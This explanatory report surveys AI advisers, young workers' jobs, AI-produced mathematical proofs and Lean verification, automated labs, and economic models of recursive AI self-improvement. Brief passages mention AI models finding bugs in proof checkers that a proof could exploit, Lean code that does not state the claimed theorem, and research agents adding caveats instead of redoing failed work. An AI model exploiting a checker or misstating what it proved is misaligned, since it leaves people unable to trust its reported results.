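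### What one adviser could see that specialists miss

The comparisons so far have been between a machine and one expert in one field. This may understate what the machine can offer, because many problems cross professional boundaries. Someone who hurts their back at work may need a doctor, a lawyer who knows the deadline for claiming compensation, and an adviser who knows how a settlement would affect their benefits. Each may give advice that is correct in their own field but undermines the advice of another. Forty-four occupations form 946 pairs, and few people have trained in both occupations in any given pair.

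There is some evidence that valuable knowledge lies in these gaps. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that one group of medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while another described blood abnormalities in Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that cuts off circulation to the fingers. The two groups rarely cited each other. Swanson, who was not a doctor, suggested that fish oil might help patients with the syndrome, and a small clinical trial later supported the idea.

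A general model has read both kinds of paper, so it has the knowledge to make such connections in almost every field, but it has to make them without being asked. The agent that advised Anna knew the tax rule and the date she had moved out but did not connect them. A client who relies on one adviser for everything also loses the second opinion that comes when a lawyer notices an accountant's mistake. Connecting knowledge across fields is probably the strongest reason to want a universal adviser, but the main tests hardly measure it, because each of their tasks belongs to a single occupation.

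### Young workers in exposed occupations

If machines could already replace professional advisers, employment should be falling in the occupations most exposed to AI, where AI can do a large share of the tasks. It should fall first among beginners, because they do much of the short, well-defined work that models do best.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though their total numbers have not clearly dropped. Both findings can be true if employers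 are recruiting less without dismissing anyone.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the decline.

Freelance work responds faster, because clients can choose differently for each project. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 Upwork freelancers and more than two million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT came out, demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became weaker predictors of who would get the job, while their hourly rate became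 a stronger one. Clients seem less willing to pay extra for expertise when a machine can supply a passable version of it.

Some of the demand has moved to projects that involve AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that these projects had larger budgets and more hours of work. That helps freelancers who already know enough to direct the machines and correct their mistakes. Most professionals gained that knowledge through years of the beginners' tasks that models now do, so employers who stop hiring beginners may later run short of people who can check the machines' advice.

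## What happens when such machines work on science?

Science speeds up most where a computer can test the answer. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including several that people had failed to solve for more than fifty years. In biology and chemistry they propose good experiments, but a person or a robot still has to run them and wait for the results.

A research project has five steps: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, testing it, checking that the test was sound, and working out what the result means. In mathematics the test is a proof, which needs no equipment, and machines are now extremely good at finding and checking proofs. They also form useful hypotheses in many fields. People still do most of the work of choosing questions and understanding results. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026)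 describes much the same division of labour, in which people set the agenda, supply the first strategies and make sense of what the machines return.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November is the best-documented case. As *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains, the hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If they do, the number of primes up to any size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

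In 1976 the mathematician Lowell Schoenfeld worked out how close that is. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is the standard estimate of it, the hypothesis implies that for all but small values of x

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π.

When x is a trillion, the right-hand side is about 1.1 million. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, so the estimate cannot be wrong by more than 0.003%. It is wrong by 38,263 primes. Mathematicians could already count that far by computer, but now they know that the bound holds however large x is.

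The argument builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov, a Soviet mathematician, used in 1969 on a simpler relative of the problem. Suppose an equation has N solutions, and someone can construct a polynomial of degree D that vanishes m times at each of them. A polynomial cannot vanish more times than its degree, so N × m is at most D, and N is at most D/m. Increasing m without increasing D as fast gives a tighter bound. But "vanishing m times" comes from calculus, and nobody knew how to do the equivalent of calculus on whole numbers.

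Alpöge chose the problem and the line of attack. He had combined two ideas in a toy version of the problem, and he steered Claude towards the full-sized situation that resembled it. Claude then did a large share of the inventing as well as the technical work. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it suggested chaining together about √X operations called theta lifts, each of which does the job of one extra "vanishing". Alpöge was not an expert in that part of mathematics.

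This took months of back-and-forth. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the science journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted this with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

### What a computer check guarantees

Alpöge released the proof only as code in Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this checking with a small program called the kernel, which must accept every step.

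The number theorist Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) lists four questions to ask before believing such a proof. Nine days later, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, answered all four for the Riemann hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
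2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean accepts it all without errors? Dozens of people compiled it.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a slightly different one? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Could the proof be exploiting a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Bugs in proof checkers are a concern. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says that AI models became very good at finding bugs this year, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. He had just written a new checker, along with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof if set theory is consistent. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

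After all this, the chance that the Riemann proof is wrong is tiny, much smaller than for a typical long proof that a few human referees have read. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement. About 290 of the results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and Buzzard estimates that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For one paper that proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary.

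Some statements are also hard to read. The AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof filled thousands of pages. Stating the theorem alone takes about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but worry that rushing it would do lasting damage.

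### Other results, with more and less human help

On 2 December, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from 1984 about how unique factorisation fails. An ordinary whole number breaks into primes in only one way. If the number system also includes the square root of −5, then 6 equals 2 × 3 but also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in each such system.

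The new theorem concerns the members of the class group that return to the starting point when multiplied by themselves five times. Each system has 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5 such members. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the average across all systems built from the square root of a negative number is exactly 2, as Cohen and Lenstra predicted. The average would be 2, for example, if three systems in four had one such member and the fourth had five.

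Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding result for 3 in 1971, and nobody had managed it for 5. According to *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mathematicians could not even show that the average stays below some fixed limit. The best earlier bound, from 2000, allowed the average to grow roughly as the fourth root of the size of the systems considered. A team of AI agents found the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano, the only human collaborator, guided them. DeepMind checked the main theorems in Lean.

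OpenAI's results of 24 November concern linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. The limits define a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and a best plan lies at one of its corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges always joins any two corners. Gil Kalai explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) that this is not always so, and the proof checker Lean verified the disproof.

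So no rule for choosing the next edge can make the simplex method fast on every problem. But OpenAI also released a strongly polynomial algorithm, an efficient one whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls these the two big open problems in optimisation. Together, the two results imply that the new algorithm does something other than walk along the edges of the original solid.

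Another result that day concerned the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in every mobile phone. Since 1965 engineers have used a method that takes about n log n steps for n samples. In October OpenAI had published AI-generated algorithms that were very slightly faster, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The November proof shows that about n√(log n) steps are enough for circuits that only add numbers and multiply them by constants, and that no method can do better on such circuits. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) reports that this result has a Lean proof too. For a million samples, n log n is about 20 million and n√(log n) about 4.5 million. These formulas leave out constant factors, so the new method may still be slower on a real phone.

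Google's new factoring algorithm shows how large that gap can be. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, describes six papers that Google's agents produced from the problem statements alone, with no mathematician involved. One gives a method for splitting large numbers into primes and improves the best fully proven speed guarantee for the first time in 34 years. But a constant in its formula is so large that the method will not make factoring faster in practice.

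### How often the machines fail

Famous proofs make the machines look more reliable than they are, because failures get less attention. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's whole October release. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 234, and proved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

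A 6% success rate is remarkably high for research. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent $1,700 to $17,000 per solved problem, less than a university pays a mathematician for a few months. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. According to Buzzard, none of the withdrawn papers came with Lean code.

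People had already written down all these problems, many of them decades ago. AI systems have ranked the 500 open problems in mathematics that they rate most important, and OpenAI's release includes apparent proofs of 90 of them. But ranking known problems is much easier than posing a new question. The Riemann hypothesis was valuable for 167 years before anyone proved it, because trying to prove it led mathematicians to new ideas. Nobody can yet tell whether a machine has posed a question that fruitful, since it usually takes years to find out.

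### Forecasts, proteins and new materials

In the natural sciences, the closest equivalent to Lean is the weather, because every forecast can be checked against it within days. Ordinary weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how air moves. Google DeepMind instead trained the hurricane model it released in 2025 on decades of past weather and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model produces dozens of possible tracks for each new storm.

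AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives cities an extra day to evacuate. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that, as of 6 September, DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of the 2026 season's storms up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts at five days. It was only about as good as the center at predicting how strong storms would be. The model predicts well, but it does not give meteorologists a new theory of hurricanes.

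A machine with robots can also run the whole cycle of experiments. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins in a mixture of cell parts instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, software checked that the robots could carry them out, the robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the data to design the next batch.

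Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes. A technician testing 100 a day would need about a year and a half of working days to do the same. The best recipe made the test protein for 40% less than the previous record. People still prepared the ingredients and supervised the work. The result covers only one protein and may not carry over to others.

*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) used a similar cycle without a laboratory. Language models proposed circuits for quantum computers, and a separate program checked and scored them. On seven of eight tasks, the circuits needed fewer quantum bits and fewer resource-intensive operations than the best known designs.

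Where no robots are available, people can do the bench work. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents built by the research organisation FutureHouse to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The agents read the literature and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris faster. They picked drugs, people tested them on cells, and the agents analysed the data and chose the next drugs. They arrived at ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. It made the cells clear more debris, but the cells were in a dish, so the experiment does not show that the drug would preserve patients' sight.

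Automated laboratories can also make many mistakes quickly. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The software had misread many of the X-ray measurements, and about two-thirds of the "new" compounds were probably known ones with their atoms arranged less regularly than the software assumed. The robots worked well, but the system had nothing to check its results the way Lean checks mathematical proofs.

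### Why waiting limits the gains

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a share w of the time goes on something that cannot be hurried, and everything else becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

Suppose that 60% of the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments and the rest is spent thinking. If the thinking becomes ten times as fast, the project goes 1.56 times as fast. Even if the thinking takes no time at all, the project goes only 1.67 times as fast. A mathematical project with only 2% unavoidable waiting could go 50 times as fast if the thinking took no time. This is a large part of why mathematics has changed so much more than biology, although mathematics also has better ways to check results.

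The 60% is not fixed, because a better scientist chooses better experiments and so needs fewer, and a good simulation can replace some of the rest. The effect can be large. A 100-week project might consist of 40 weeks of thinking, 16 exploratory experiments of three weeks each, and a final 12-week trial to confirm the result.

| What changes | Weeks left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 |
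| Thinking becomes instant | 60 | 1.7 |
| It also takes only 8 exploratory experiments | 36 | 2.8 |
| Simulation replaces 6 of those 8 | 18 | 5.6 |
| No exploratory experiments are needed | 12 | 8.3 |

So the reply is right that 1.67 is too pessimistic, but the speed-up still has a ceiling, which the confirming trial sets.

There is some evidence that machines choose experiments well. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In 2025, before publishing the answer, they put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, which generates and ranks hypotheses. After two days, its top hypothesis was the one their experiments had confirmed. Penadés said that having this hypothesis at the start would have saved years. But the system had one of the team's earlier papers, which contained an important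 clue. In AI research, where experiments run on computers, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best human attempts.

Simulation is a weaker reply, because it works best where people have already done many experiments. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about fifty years. No such collection exists for most questions about how a new drug will affect a whole person. Even with a perfect choice of drug, doctors would have to wait to see whether patients lived longer. Researchers in the Swedish mammography trial had to follow women until their next screening to learn how many cancers the first one had missed.

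Amdahl's formula also applies to one project at a time. Even if a laboratory cannot finish a project sooner, it can run more projects at once, and tireless copies could design and analyse thousands. A field might then make ten times as many discoveries a year, although each one took almost as long as before. That would need roughly ten times as many laboratories, robots and trial volunteers, which cannot be copied as software can.

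### Who can read it all?

Theoretical computer scientists are already struggling with the volume of papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee that selects papers for STOC, a leading conference in the field, explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the rules it is trying out for 2027, each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

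The two previous editions had drawn about 800 submissions. In November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665, despite the new limit. Giving each submission three ten-hour reviews would take about 50,000 hours, or 25 working years. The video requirement is clever because it tests whether any author understands the proof, which a Lean certificate cannot do. It will work less well if authors learn to recite explanations that a machine has written.

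Universities have a similar problem when they hire. Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory professors wants hiring committees to consider any work a candidate produced before July 2026 but at most three works from then on, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A long list of publications used to be decent evidence of ability, but it is much weaker evidence if a good theorem costs a few hundred dollars.

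Machines can take over some of the checking. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had written his own 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Ravi Vakil put it online around the time of Alpöge's announcement. Readers using AI models found problems in it within hours, according to Torres, whereas human referees might have needed months.

People are slower to understand the results. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version of the Alpöge–Claude proof would run to about 60,000 pages. But *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers, with help from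 three AI systems. The second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has checked but calls this an appeal to authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he does not know such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Mathematicians did not meet this high standard before AI either. Many relied on the classification of finite simple groups, but few worked through all of it.

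If people don't read a proof, an engineer who only needs the theorem loses nothing, but mathematicians lose methods they could use in later proofs. They also choose their questions partly by seeing where an old argument breaks down, which they can't do with a proof they haven't read. People may recover most of what is lost if machines become good at explaining their proofs. The work on the Riemann proof suggests that machines can at least make a proof much shorter.

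Results in biology and chemistry are harder to check than formal proofs. Proof-checking software cannot detect a misread X-ray, and another laboratory may need months to repeat an experiment that an agent can write up in minutes.

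## Would they speed up the making of better machines?

AI models already speed up the development of better ones, though people still run the work. In one early example, AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind built around a language model, found improvements that cut the training time of such models by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of its development work to its models, but that no model can yet design and build its own successor unaided.

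I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that this doesn't follow. Improvements may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or the machines may run short of other things they need, such as chips. So we can't settle the argument without measuring these quantities.

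### Good's explosion as an equation

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. If a new training method produces an equally good model with half the computing, A doubles. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A doubled about every nine months.

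In a standard economic model of research, the growth rate of A is

c × L^λ × A^(−β),

where L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well effort adds up. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52% faster, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%, because researchers have already made the easier improvements.

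L depends on hiring while people do the research, but once machines do it, L depends on A, because doubling the software's efficiency allows twice as many copies to run on the same chips. If L grows in step with A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ/β exceeds 1.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7% (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07). With β at 0.75, each doubling cuts it by about 10% (2^−0.15 ≈ 0.90). If the first doubling takes a year in every case, the number of doublings after longer periods is:

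| Years | β = 0.5 (λ/β = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (λ/β = 1) | β = 0.75 (λ/β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 16 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 14 | 40 | 14 | 8.9 |

When β is 0.5, A reaches infinity just before the end of the fifteenth year. Real software can't do that, so the formula must fail before then. After five years, the explosive case is less than one doubling ahead of steady growth, so anyone measuring it then could easily miss the acceleration.

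A large burst of progress is possible even if the ratio is below 1. Suppose that when the machines take over, they supply ten times the effort of the human researchers they replace. Growth immediately becomes about four times as fast (10^0.6 ≈ 4). With β at 0.75, it then slows by 10% each time A doubles, returning to the old rate only after A has grown 10,000-fold. If A had been doubling every year, the machines would make 13 years' worth of progress in about seven years, including more than three years' worth in the first year.

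The formula treats better software as more copies of the same researcher, but better software can also do things that earlier software couldn't. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately. It treats research as many tasks that all have to get done, so more copies help little while some tasks still need a person. Greater capability matters because it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

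### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, had worked out a similar model 41 years earlier in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which considered machines that make hardware cheaper. Let C be the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial, with the initial human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Spending on artificial computer scientists continues at a constant rate R, so C grows at the rate R × x. The percentage growth rate of x is proportional to C. The human community alone doubles x every four years, so a community twice as large doubles it every two.

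Together these assumptions give

dC/dt = k(C² − 1)/2 + R,

where k is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. The squared term causes the explosion. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself doubles at regular intervals, but one that grows in proportion to its square doubles at shorter and shorter intervals and reaches infinity on a definite date.

If R is 1, the first year's spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, and Solomonoff put the infinity point 4.62 years away. He put it 11.11 years away for an R of 0.1 and 21.51 years away for an R of 0.01, so a budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long.

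Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would be a thousand times cheaper by 2025. Ten thousand such machines would then cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from that point makes R equal to 0.1, so his equations would reach infinity in about 2036. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations have broken down, but he thought the community could easily grow a hundredfold in those last 11 years.

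In the notation of the newer model, Solomonoff set λ to 1 and β to 0, which means he assumed that doubling the research effort doubles the rate of progress and that ideas never get harder to find. In an afterthought he suggested that λ might be larger than 1, because the parts of one big machine can share everything they know, while human scientists can only talk to one another. Experience so far suggests otherwise, since Carlini's 16 copies of Claude overwrote one another's work, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

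### Putting numbers on λ and β

We can estimate λ/β from history. If A and research effort have both grown steadily, the extra effort must have just made up for the extra difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort.

Computer chips are the best-known example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping chip density growing at about 35% a year took roughly 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Effort therefore grew by about 7% a year, and the ratio of density growth to effort growth was about 5. So ideas for better chips did get harder to find, contrary to what Solomonoff thought, but slowly enough that this would only have delayed his explosion.

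AI software has a much shorter history, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much effort went into it. Whitfill and Wu call the evidence that Ege Erdil and colleagues collected in 2024 imperfect and mixed, and say the ratio may be above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought, also thought it could well exceed 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden then used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

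With λ at 0.6, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 46% at the low end of that range (a ratio of 0.4) and raises it by 35% at the high end (a ratio of 3.6). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the growing difficulty of finding ideas probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but warns that this conclusion rests on limited data and simplified models.

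Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their calculation, progress would keep accelerating if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came out. Over five points, gains of 9% compound to 54%, whereas gains of 15% double productivity.

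If the estimate is right, the feedback was still too weak in September 2026. But the estimate is very rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, called the calculation a first draft. They reviewed the likely reasons an acceleration would fade and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

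### Can more thinking make up for too few chips?

Researchers disagree most about whether the computing needed for experiments would limit the speedup. A million copies might think of a million ways to improve a model, but finding out which ones work requires training test models, which uses the same scarce chips the copies run on.

Whitfill and Wu express the problem as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. Suppose both matter equally at the start, and the amount of thinking then rises a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same. If σ is 2, the total research input rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of additional thinking could raise it beyond double.

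This makes the condition for an explosion depend on σ. When σ is above 1, an explosion still requires only that λ/β exceed 1. When σ is exactly 1, only the part of λ that comes from thinking counts. If that part is half, a ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.6 and no explosion occurs. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, partly because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion.

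To estimate σ, they looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to staff, the companies bought far more computing per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58 and suggests that thinking and computing can easily replace each other. But the companies' models also grew enormously. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, each experiment became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. Counting experiments instead of computing gives a σ of about zero, which means that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

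The data are too limited to show which version is right. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much computing on research as on training. The answer depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. A laboratory that can learn what it needs from models a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this removes the bottleneck only if the machines keep getting better at extrapolating, because a one-off gain, however large, doesn't change the condition for an explosion.

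### Getting more from each experiment

Another way round the bottleneck is to waste fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. It used eight AI research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and their details were kept secret so that no model could learn the answers in advance. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming in every run. Each attempt could use one data-centre chip for 40 hours.

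Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions and without AI help in choosing experiments. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard. A model that matched that attempt's final score in 20 hours of computing instead of 40 earned a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

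The trend matters more for the explosion argument. The best models' multiplier had been doubling every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled about every three months. In the bottleneck model, choosing experiments twice as well is like having twice as many chips to run them on, so this improvement helps even if thinking and experiments can't replace each other at all.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into two existing forecasts. In the AI Futures Model, better choice of research could by itself make each doubling of progress come faster than the last. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the new figure raised the chance of this from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the new figure makes progress self-sustaining over most of the plausible range, but only if AI directs every experiment and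 no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of the money, the feedback is too weak whenever experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations, and some of their other results suggest caution. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. An explosion would require better answers as well as quicker ones, and although the models now reach good answers much sooner, their best answers are not improving any faster than before.

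The models also relied on known ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions the models submitted, and none contained a part new to the literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent something new.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and spent eight hours making a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task again had a single number to improve.

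### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that has no such number. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main question of each paper, six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to AI chips. The agent had to write its own paper on each question, and members of the original team graded it as if they were reviewing for the conference.

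They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. But the agents had done all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas also resembled those of the original researchers.

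The agents got into trouble when those ideas had their first setbacks. One agent was working on how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. It tried six approaches and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. With 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers also kept telling the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

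Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. The team could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

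This seems to contradict TasteVal. Newer models don't explain the difference, because Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, and its multiplier was 0.84, close to the best experts. So the same model can nearly match an expert when each experiment returns a score, but fail badly when it has to decide what would count as an answer. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. They also noticed that the strongest experts repeated experiments to check whether a result was a fluke, but Fable 5.1 rarely did. Opus 4.8's agents made a similar mistake when they dropped good ideas after one weak test.

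Models also do poorly on other tests of judgement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on papers available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test is harsh in that a brilliant idea nobody published would count as a miss. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly fail to pick better questions.

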